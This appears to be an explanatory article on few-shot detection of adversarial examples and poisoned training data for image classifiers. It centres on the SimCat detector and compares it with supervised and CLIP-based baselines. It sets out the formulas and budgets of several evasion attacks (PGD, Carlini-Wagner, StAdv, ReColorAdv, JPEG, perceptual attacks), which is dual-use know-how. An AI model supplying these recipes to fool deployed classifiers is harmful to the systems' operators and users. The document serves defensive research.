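# Few-shot detection of adversarial examples and poisoned data, and how it generalises to unseen attacks

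## What are adversarial examples and poisoned data, and what must a detector recognise?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as digits, breeds of dog or traffic signs. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures, and two kinds of tampering can make them fail. In an evasion attack, an attacker slightly alters a picture so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training pictures so that the trained classifier makes the mistakes the attacker wants. A detector is a separate model that labels an input clean or attacked, so that a system can reject the attacked ones. Few-shot detection means trying to build such a detector from very few examples, sometimes two to twenty-five per attack. Researchers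 count these examples in shots, so a 5-shot detector learns from five clean and five attacked pictures.

Few-shot detection matters because attackers keep inventing new methods, and defenders have few examples of a method when they first meet it. In *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, Moayeri and Feizi (2021) present SimCat, a detector built for this situation. They tested it on eight evasion attacks that differ considerably in what they change about an image and how they limit the change.

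### The classifier and its gradient

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Each number runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 255 in a stored file. The network turns this list into one raw score per class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes the list as x and the scores, called logits, as Z(x). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the most probable class.

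The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the network does on a picture x whose correct class is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. It is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters to reduce the loss. To do this it uses the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how fast the loss changes with each parameter.

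An attacker uses the same tool differently, keeping the parameters fixed and computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇L. Each entry shows whether raising or lowering one pixel value would increase the loss. If thousands of pixel values each move slightly in the direction that raises the loss, the effects add up to a wrong answer. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 err by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Inception v3 is a well-known classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

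An adversarial example for a picture x is a picture x′ that the classifier gets wrong and that satisfies d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d measures the distance between pictures and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The threat model consists of d, ε and an assumption about what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but can often attack a substitute network and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

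### Evasion, poisoning and what reaches the detector

In evasion, the attacker alters a picture given to a classifier already in use, and the classifier misclassifies that same picture, so the detector has to judge each incoming input on its own. In poisoning, the attacker slips altered pictures into the training set before training ends, and the error appears later on a different, unaltered picture. In clean-label poisoning, the altered pictures carry their correct labels, and Moayeri and Feizi point out that the trained model's accuracy stays high, so nothing seems wrong. A detector can still help by screening the training set and discarding whatever it flags.

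An adversarial example x′ is defined in relation to the original picture x, but a detector receives a picture without its original, so it cannot measure the distance between the two or check it against the budget. It can instead learn whether altered pictures as a group differ from natural ones in some regular way.

### Why reject an input instead of classifying it correctly?

It would be better, of course, to have a classifier that gives the right answer in spite of the attack. The main method for this is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a problem with two layers:

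minimise over the parameters θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack solves the inner maximisation by finding the most damaging allowed change δ, and training solves the outer minimisation by choosing parameters that keep even that damage small.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures and takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the larger network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Even after adversarial training, its accuracy under a strong attack was only 45.8%. Each training step also requires running an attack. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, report that a version of the method took about five days on four graphics processors for ImageNet-100, a hundred-class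 subset of ImageNet. At that speed, a defender could not keep up with new attacks by retraining for each one.

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged, so an operator can add it to a running system, retrain it separately and remove it later. Moayeri and Feizi add that defences which harden the classifier's predictions do not apply to poisoning. But a detector also offers less than those defences, because a rejected image remains unclassified and a person or fallback procedure has to handle it. With a false alarm, the system therefore loses a correct answer that it would otherwise have given.

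### Projected gradient descent

Most papers use one of three distances to measure the change δ = x′ − x, and Carlini and Wagner define all three. The ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that differ. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, so an ℓ∞ limit allows every pixel to change, but none by more than that limit.

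The simplest ℓ∞ attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). Every value moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its slope. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, this single step cut an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many smaller steps of size α. After each step it projects the picture back into the allowed region, which means moving it to the nearest point within the budget. It is "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. With Π for the projection and g for the gradient at the current picture xₖ, the two versions are:

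- ℓ∞: xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(g) ), where Π cuts each value's total change back to between −ε and +ε.
- ℓ2: xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ ), where Π shrinks the whole change δ by the factor ε / ‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε.

Both versions also keep every pixel value within the valid range. Suppose an attack with ε = 8 and α = 5 is partway through changing four pixel values on the 0–255 scale. The change so far is (+6, −2, −3, 0), which has a Euclidean length of 7, and the gradient has length 0.5.

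| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 120 | 64 | 200 | 253 |
| Current xₖ | 126 | 62 | 197 | 253 |
| Gradient g | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞: after the step | 131 | 57 | 202 | 258 |
| ℓ∞: after projection | 128 | 57 | 202 | 255 |
| ℓ2: after the step | 128 | 61 | 199 | 257 |
| ℓ2: after projection | 126.7 | 61.5 | 199.2 | 255 |

Under ℓ∞, all four values move by 5, whatever the size of their slopes. Pixel 1 would then be 11 above its original value, so the projection lowers it to 128. Pixel 4 stops at 255, the maximum brightness. Under ℓ2, each value moves in proportion to its slope, so pixel 4 moves the most. The total change after the step is (+8, −3, −1, +4), which has length about 9.5. The projection multiplies all four entries by 8/9.5, or about 0.84, and clipping at 255 then lowers pixel 4.

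PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD has since been the standard test.

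### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and makes the loss as large as it can. Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that produces the wrong class. For a target class t their ℓ2 attack solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( [largest logit other than Zₜ(x′)] − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The misclassification term, f, is 3 if the correct class has a logit of 5, the target class has a logit of 2, and all other classes have lower logits. It falls to zero when the target's logit equals the correct class's. The constant κ, usually 0, sets how far past that point the attack should push. A larger κ produces errors with higher confidence but requires larger changes to the input.

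The weight c sets how much misclassification counts relative to distance. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the picture unchanged. If it is too large, the search moves quickly to the wrong class without limiting the distance. Carlini and Wagner use bisection to find the smallest c that still yields a misclassification. On handwritten digits, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with c above 1 always succeeded but changed the picture more than necessary. The size of the change also depends on the form of f. Of the seven candidates they compared, the best gave changes about a third the size of those from the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly recommended.

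Their paper covers only targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks, *CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes an attack method, defines f as the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, again with a floor of −κ. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) makes the same substitution and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 tends to leave a fainter trace for a detector to find than PGD does, because it stops near the border between two classes. PGD's objective does not favour perturbations smaller than its budget allows.

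### Moving pixels, remapping colours, altering compression

Three of SimCat's eight attacks do not add a separate small number to each pixel value. StAdv, from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, moves pixels about. It gives each position in the new picture a small arrow (Δu, Δv) that points to the place in the original from which to fetch the colour. Where the arrow ends between pixels, the method blends the four nearest. The attacker then chooses the whole field of arrows F to minimise

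L_adv(F) + τ · L_flow(F)

in which L_adv is a Carlini-Wagner misclassification term and L_flow adds up the differences between the arrows of neighbouring pixels. A field in which neighbours move together costs little, so the picture bends smoothly instead of breaking up into noise. With τ = 0.05 the attack succeeded on 99.56% of attempts against one CIFAR-10 network and 98.84% against a much larger one.

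ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), uses a single function to map each colour to another across the entire picture. If one patch of a certain green turns slightly bluer, every patch of that green does. The attacker looks for the function that minimises a Carlini-Wagner term. One constraint limits how far any colour may move, and a smoothness term, similar to the one in StAdv, makes similar colours change in similar ways. The attack produces different adversarial pictures in red-green-blue coordinates than in CIELUV, a colour system closer to human vision.

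Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced the JPEG attack in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. JPEG compression divides a picture into small patches and describes each as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, with one coefficient per pattern. The attacker runs PGD on these coefficients under an ℓ∞ limit, then converts them back to pixels. A small change to one coefficient spreads over a whole patch as a faint ripple. JPEG's rounding step has no useful gradient, so Kang and colleagues used an earlier technique that makes the whole process differentiable.

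### A distance learned from a network

The last two attacks use a distance that is meant to follow human sight. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, is the work of Zhang and others in 2018, and Laidlaw and colleagues use a version of it without extra learned weights. One feeds both pictures to a trained network and records the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces. At each position of a layer one scales the activations to length one, then divides the layer by √(w·h), where w and h are its width and height, so that large layers do not swamp small ones. Strung together, the results form a long vector φ(x), and the distance is

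d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Laidlaw and colleagues checked this against human judgement by showing people a picture for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then a second picture, and asking whether the two pictures were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance, computed with an older image network called AlexNet, correlated with the share of "different" answers at r = 0.94.

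Perceptual PGD (PPGD) is PGD with LPIPS as the limit. The difficulty lies in the step, because the distance is now itself the output of a network. Let J be the matrix of slopes of φ with respect to the pixels. For small changes the LPIPS distance is about ‖Jδ‖₂, and the best step of size η is

δ* = η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖(J⁺)ᵀg‖₂

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. If φ were just the list of pixels, J would be the identity matrix and the formula would shrink to the ℓ2 step, η · g / ‖g‖₂. For a real network the inverse costs too much to compute, so the attack approximates it with five rounds of a standard iterative method.

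The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows with any excess. The search starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result exceeds the budget. LPA was the strongest attack in the study. At a medium budget, it succeeded on 98.4% of attempts against a classifier hardened against LPA; the corresponding figure for ℓ2 attacks was 59.0%.

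For their ImageNet tests, Moayeri and Feizi used seven of these attacks at the human study's "large" budgets, and added Carlini-Wagner attacks on another 200 pictures.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Large budget | Viewers who answered "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ∞ | pixel values | 8 (scale 0–255) | 39% |
| PGD-ℓ2 | pixel values | 2,400 (scale 0–255) | 51% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | pixel values, as little as possible | no fixed budget | not in the study |
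| JPEG-ℓ∞ | compression coefficients | 0.25 | 51% |
| StAdv | positions of pixels | 0.1 | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | colours, by one rule | 0.12 | 75% |
| PPGD | pixel values, limited by LPIPS | 1 | 25% |
| LPA | pixel values, limited by LPIPS | 1 | 45% |

Viewers answered "different" for only 4.1% of identical pairs, so many of the changes at these budgets were visible. Adversarial examples are usually described as imperceptible, which fits the study's small budgets, where viewers answered "different" for 6% to 14% of altered pairs, but not most of the images SimCat was trained and tested on. Subtler attacks may well be harder to detect.

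### Why a limit in one distance says little about another

Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are then as large as they can be, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. Xiao and colleagues make this point about one-pixel shifts in general. A change can also be small by one distance and large by the other. An ℓ2 budget of 2,400 on the 0–255 scale allows 88 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour picture to change from 0 to 255, and each of those changes is about thirty times the ℓ∞ budget of 8.

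Defences have the same mismatch. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet-100 against one attack at a time, then tested them against each of the others, at medium budgets. The table below shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
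| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 |
| StAdv | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| LPIPS-limited attacks | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 |

Training against StAdv or ReColorAdv protects against almost no other attacks. ℓ2 training is a partial exception, and it protects better against JPEG attacks than against ℓ2 attacks. The classifier trained with LPIPS is robust to all five attacks in the table, though it was trained on none of them. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to LPIPS giving similar values to the different kinds of attack, whereas pixel distances give very different ones. However, LPA reduced this classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

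Kang and colleagues had already found that training a classifier against stronger versions of one attack can make it less robust to others. They scored each classifier relative to one trained on the attack being tested, with 100 meaning equal performance. When they raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 32, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Testing only ℓ∞ attacks would have shown an improvement. They call an attack "unforeseen" if the designer of a defence did not know about it. For detectors, an "unseen" attack is a type that had no examples in the training data. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies a defender who keeps training a classifier as new kinds of attack appear.

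These figures are for classifiers and may not apply to detectors, because a detector has to respond to the change to a picture that a robust classifier has to ignore.

### Counting a detector's errors

Most detectors produce a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that one of them judges 100 attacked and 100 clean pictures, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
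|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| Clean | 10 (false positives) | 90 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of right verdicts, (80 + 90) / 200 = 85%. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked pictures that set off the alarm, here 80%, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean pictures that do so, here 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, 80 / 90 or about 89%. F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate in their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

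F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 190 ≈ 84%

Changing the mix of clean and attacked pictures changes a detector's accuracy, precision and F1, but not its true-positive and false-positive rates. Random guessing is 50% accurate on a balanced test like this one, and 12.5% accurate when the task is to name which of eight equally common attacks produced a picture.

Everything in the table depends on the threshold. A lower one catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), removes this dependence. It is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. If three attacked pictures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the attacked picture scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 78%. Random guessing again gives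 50%. A detector in use still needs a threshold, and a common way to set it is to run the detector on clean data and accept a chosen false-positive rate. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) reports AUC for its detector and gives 5% as an example of such a rate.

The bypass rate is the share of successful attacks that the detector misses. It leaves out altered pictures that the classifier still gets right, because they have done no harm. If 60 of the 100 attacked pictures above fool the classifier and 15 of those 60 raise no alarm, the bypass rate is 25%. The rate depends heavily on whether the attack is oblivious (designed to fool only the classifier) or adaptive (designed to evade the detector as well).

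## How can a detector be trained on five examples?

SimCat can be trained on five examples because most of it is a large network that other researchers had already trained on ordinary photographs, with no attacks among them. Moayeri and Feizi leave this network unchanged and use the five examples only to fit a simple linear rule to its output.

### A fixed encoder and a linear rule

An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar contents usually have similar embeddings. SimCat's encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 24 million parameters, and it produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers. Moayeri and Feizi downloaded it from Falcon and Cho (*A Framework For Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning And Designing A New Approach*, 2020), who had trained it on ImageNet. The encoder accepts pictures of different sizes,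 from 32-by-32 house numbers to 224-by-224 photographs.

With φ(x) for the embedding of a picture x, the detector computes a score

s(x) = w · φ(x) + b

and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. Here w is a list of 2,048 weights, one for each number in the embedding, and b is a single constant. The dot means that the detector multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training therefore has to find 2,049 values.

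To train the detector, the defender runs the clean and attacked pictures through the encoder once, stores their embeddings and fits w and b. When a new attack appears, they refit w and b with a few examples of it and leave the encoder unchanged.

### How the encoder learns without labels

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the method used to train the encoder. It is self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from pictures without human labels. For each of the N pictures in a batch, SimCLR makes two random views by cropping the picture, distorting its colours and blurring it. For each view, the network must then identify which of the other 2N − 1 views came from the same picture. With a batch of 4,096 pictures, each view has one match and 8,190 non-matches.

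During training the network has two parts. The encoder turns a view into the 2,048-number embedding h, and a small second network, the projection head, turns h into a shorter list z. For a view i whose match is j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log( exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) )

where k runs over all views except i. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two lists, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count. This is a contrastive loss, because it rewards the network for placing matching views close together and other views far apart.

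Suppose a batch has only two pictures, so each view has one match and two non-matches. If the similarities are 0.8 for the match and 0.2 and 0 for the non-matches, and τ is 0.5, the fraction is about 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Raising the match's similarity to 1 and lowering both non-matches' similarities to −0.2 reduces the loss to 0.17.

The colour distortion keeps the network from matching crops by colour alone. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without the distortion a network could match them and learn nothing about shapes or objects. Chen and colleagues found that cropping and colour distortion together gave much better embeddings than either did alone.

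An encoder can keep information that its training loss encourages it to ignore. Contrastive training teaches the network to give two views of a picture the same z despite blurring and other alterations. An attack is also a small alteration, so this training could make attacks harder to detect. But SimCLR discards the projection head, which produces z, after training and keeps only the encoder, which produces h. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the alterations used in training, then trained a small network to tell noisy pictures from the originals. It was right 99.5% of the time using h but only 59.6% using z, when guessing would give 50%. The head had removed most of the information about noise, while h, which SimCat uses, had kept nearly all of it. The experiment tested random noise rather than adversarial changes, and the small network was not limited to five examples.

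Pretraining takes the most computation. Chen and colleagues needed about an hour and a half on 128 cores of Google's specialised processors for 100 passes through ImageNet, and SimCat's encoder had 800 passes. A defender who downloads the encoder doesn't have to repeat this pretraining.

### Why the fit has a single best answer

SimCat finds w and b by regularised logistic regression. It first converts the score into a probability that the picture is attacked, p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x))). With y = 1 for attacked pictures and y = 0 for clean ones, it then solves

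minimise over w and b: Σ [ −y log p(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ] + λ(‖w‖² + b²)

The sum is the cross-entropy loss over the training pictures. The last term is the regularisation, which penalises large weights. Moayeri and Feizi set λ to 1 throughout.

This problem is convex, which means the quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl. An attacked picture contributes log(1 + e^(−s)) and a clean one log(1 + e^s). Both curves bend upwards as s changes, and s is a linear function of w and b because the embedding is fixed. A sum of such curves also bends upwards, and the penalty gives the bowl exactly one lowest point. An ordinary solver will find that point from any starting position. Moayeri and Feizi report in the supplement to their paper that all their fits converged within 1,500 iterations.

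If training also changed the encoder, the score would no longer be linear in the unknown values, and the guarantee would not hold. The result could then depend on the starting point, the order of the examples and when training stopped. People normally decide when to stop by checking the model on labelled pictures kept out of training, but a defender with only ten pictures needs all of them for training.

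### Why separating the training pictures proves nothing

A convex problem has a best fit to the training pictures, but this fit may still be a poor detector, because a few points in a space of many dimensions are easy to separate whatever their labels. In a plane, a straight line can split any three points into any two groups, unless all three lie on one line. Similarly, a flat boundary in 2,048 dimensions can almost always split up to 2,049 points into any two groups. Even SimCat's largest training set, with 1,600 pictures, is below this limit. A detector could therefore separate ten training pictures perfectly even if their labels were random.

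Infinitely many boundaries separate the examples, and most would be useless on new pictures. The penalty determines which one SimCat learns. Without it, there would be no best solution, because once a boundary separates the examples, doubling all the weights always lowers the loss.

If w and b are zero, every picture has p = ½ and contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, so ten pictures contribute 6.9. The best solution must do at least as well, so with λ = 1 its ‖w‖² + b² cannot exceed 6.9. For 1,600 pictures the limit is about 1,109. The penalty therefore restrains the weights most when there are fewest examples, which is also when the data give the least information about where the boundary should go.

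At the lowest point of the bowl the slope is zero, and this gives a formula for the weights:

w = (1/2λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)

Attacked embeddings enter the sum with a plus sign and clean ones with a minus sign. If the penalty is strong enough to keep every pᵢ near ½, w points from the average clean embedding towards the average attacked one. If each clean picture is also the original of an attacked one, w points along the average shift that the attack causes. What the detector learns carries over to new pictures only if the attack moves different pictures' embeddings in a similar direction. Averaging a few shifts is then enough to bring out their common part, whereas shifts in unrelated directions would largely cancel.

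In a made-up example, an embedding represents a picture with two numbers. The first describes the picture's content, and the second rises from 1 to 2 when someone attacks the picture.

| Training set | Clean | Attacked | Attacked average minus clean average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked versions of the same pictures | (5, 1), (−3, 1) | (5, 2), (−3, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Attacked versions of other pictures | (5, 1), (−3, 1) | (4, 2), (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

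With matched pairs, the content cancels out and the rule uses only the trace of the attack. If the pictures are unrelated, the rule gives content twice the weight of the trace. It then scores a new clean picture at (6, 1) as 13 and an attacked one at (−4, 2) as −6, although the attacked one should score higher. Differences in content even out with more examples. Moayeri and Feizi expected matched pairs to give a more precise boundary, but found that arbitrary clean pictures also worked.

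The detector applies one threshold to all images, so even the right direction is useless if natural images differ along it by more than the attack moves them.

### Embedding distance and human perception

Moayeri and Feizi chose SimCLR because distances between its embeddings seemed to match the differences people notice. They used the pictures and answers from the human study by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covered 21 combinations of attack and strength. For each combination, they compared the average distance between the embeddings of the original and altered pictures with the share of viewers who had answered "different". The correlation was r = 0.854.

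The recolouring attacks at large budgets fitted worst. Viewers noticed them easily, but they moved the embeddings less than the other attacks would suggest. Moayeri and Feizi attribute this to the colour distortion in SimCLR's training, which makes the encoder less sensitive to colour. Without the recolouring attacks, the correlation rises to 0.892. They also found that embedding distances, like distances under LPIPS (the learned measure behind two of the eight attacks), were similar across kinds of attack.

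LPIPS correlated even better with the viewers' answers. But its AlexNet version describes each picture with more than 500,000 numbers, and Moayeri and Feizi preferred SimCLR's 2,048.

These correlations give some reason to hope that one embedding can register many kinds of attack. They are weaker evidence that a detector will work, because embeddings can move a long way without moving in a common direction, and a detector does not have the original input to measure the distance from. Also, if embedding distance follows what people can see, the changes they cannot see should move the embedding least, and those are the changes for which a detector is most needed. The ImageNet tests do not show whether this happens, because they use only large and often visible changes.

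### Results on house numbers and photographs

Moayeri and Feizi first ran tests on SVHN, a collection of small photographs of house numbers. They attacked the photographs with 40-step PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), and trained a separate detector for each of these two attacks. On ImageNet, they used a single detector for all eight attacks. For both datasets, they kept each attacked picture and its original together in either the training set or the test set. They repeated every experiment ten times with different training pictures and averaged the results.

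They compared SimCat with two other detectors, both based on a ResNet-50 trained to classify labelled ImageNet pictures. The fixed baseline freezes this network and fits the same logistic regression to its second-to-last layer. The fine-tuned baseline trains the network further on the clean and attacked pictures, for 50 passes. The table gives detection accuracy in per cent, and the baselines' figures are calculated from SimCat's reported gains over them.

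| Examples per attack | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN, PGD-ℓ∞:** SimCat | 77.3 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 94.2 | – |
| Fixed baseline | 62.3 | 68.6 | 74.5 | 82.5 | 85.8 | – |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 52.2 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 92.2 | – |
| **SVHN, PGD-ℓ2:** SimCat | 63.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 85.7 | – |
| Fixed baseline | 54.5 | 60.4 | 63.1 | 68.6 | 73.7 | – |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 50.3 | 52.6 | 58.0 | 74.1 | 66.5 | – |
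| **ImageNet, eight attacks:** SimCat | – | 68.5 | 71.5 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 79.2 |
| Fixed baseline | – | 62.1 | 64.1 | 66.9 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | – | 67.8 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 76.4 |

On SVHN, SimCat needed only two attacked pictures and two clean ones to reach 77.3% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack. Moayeri and Feizi report over 85% accuracy with five pairs in the abstract of the published paper, but 82.5% in their results. SimCat passes 85% only with ten pairs.

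The ℓ2 attack was harder to detect, possibly because it changes the pictures less. An SVHN picture has 3,072 pixel values, and if an ℓ∞ attack changes all of them by 8/255, the total change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The ℓ2 attack's total change was limited to a length of 1.0.

On ImageNet, "five per attack" means five examples of each of eight attacks plus an equal number of clean pictures, or 80 training pictures in total. SimCat's accuracy with these was 68.5%. With 100 pictures on SVHN, it reached 85.7% and 94.2% on the two attacks. Detection on ImageNet is harder because one linear rule has to cover changes to pixels, colours, positions and compression coefficients. Accuracy there rises by only two to three points with each doubling of the examples. At 100 examples per attack, it shows no sign of levelling off, but the detector still misclassifies about one picture in five.

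Two details of the ImageNet attacks may affect these figures. Seven of the attacks came from the human study, in which Laidlaw and colleagues had attacked classifiers already hardened against the same attack. Attacks on ordinary classifiers may leave different traces. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Moayeri and Feizi fixed the weight c at 0.25 to match the large budgets of the other attacks, but searching for the smallest value that works is part of what makes this attack hard to detect.

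### Does self-supervision make the difference?

SimCat beat the fixed baseline in every test, by 11.5 and 12.2 points on average for the two SVHN attacks and by 6.2 points on ImageNet. Moayeri and Feizi conclude that self-supervised features separate clean from attacked pictures better than features learned from labels. The comparison is good in several ways, because both detectors use the same type of network, the same pretraining pictures and the same solver.

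But the two encoders differ in more than the use of labels. As Chen and colleagues point out, SimCLR also alters the training pictures differently, uses a different loss and adds a projection head. The head may be especially important, because SimCat reads a layer that the head separates from the training loss, while the fixed baseline reads the layer directly below the final classification. In Chen and colleagues' noise experiment, switching between the layers before and after the head changed accuracy by 40 points. Perhaps an earlier layer of the supervised network would also have done better. Moayeri and Feizi tried only one self-supervised encoder, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

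With five examples per attack on ImageNet, the fine-tuned baseline scored 67.8%, only 0.7 points below SimCat. The published averages don't include any measure of variation across the ten trials, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance. With more examples, SimCat led by 2.8 to 4.3 points. So features learned from labels can be nearly as useful for this task as SimCat's, if they are fine-tuned.

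On SVHN, by contrast, fine-tuning on five pairs did little better than guessing. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, and Moayeri and Feizi suggest that supervised features degrade more when the pictures differ from those used in pretraining. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that five examples per attack means ten training pictures on SVHN but 80 on ImageNet. With 100 pictures on SVHN, the fine-tuned network came within two points of SimCat against the ℓ∞ attack.

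Against the ℓ2 attack, though, it was 19 points behind. Its accuracy had fallen from 74.1% to 66.5% when the number of examples doubled from 25 to 50. Moayeri and Feizi attribute the drop to overfitting, but more examples should normally reduce overfitting, so unstable training seems at least as likely. Neither linear detector had such a drop, and this steadiness is the clearest advantage of freezing the encoder. It does not depend on how the encoder was trained.

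### Tests of newer encoders

SimCLR dates from 2020, and most newer work on detection uses CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP's training is also contrastive, but it matches each picture with its caption instead of with another view of the same picture.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, added small trainable components to CLIP and tested the resulting detector on photographs of faces. Its accuracy was about 99.8% or higher on each of eight attacks, but they trained it on 1,999 clean and 8,000 attacked pictures, and all eight attacks follow the classifier's gradient in related ways. For one of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method, they also trained a ResNet-18, a small conventional network, which reached 97.9%, against 99.9% for the CLIP detector. The test set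 had four attacked pictures for each clean one, so labelling every picture as attacked would have given 80% accuracy. With thousands of examples the task was evidently easy enough for an ordinary network, and we cannot infer from these results how CLIP would do with five.

At the other extreme, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, fit a detector to 200 clean pictures and no attacked ones. CLIP can place sentences and pictures in the same space, so they measure how close a picture is to ten descriptions such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They find the direction in which these ten similarities vary most across the clean pictures, and score a new picture by its position along that direction. They attacked four classifiers, none of them CLIP, on small ImageNet pictures. The table shows the range of AUC over the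 four classifiers, and includes a standard wavelet formula that estimates the noise in a picture without a neural network.

| Attack | CLIP detector | Wavelet noise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 95.4–99.7% | 87.3–97.4% |
| Square (a black-box attack) | 93.6–98.2% | 56.9–70.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.8–86.3% | 50.4–50.9% |
| DeepFool (seeks a very small change) | 63.5–85.6% | 50.0–50.6% |

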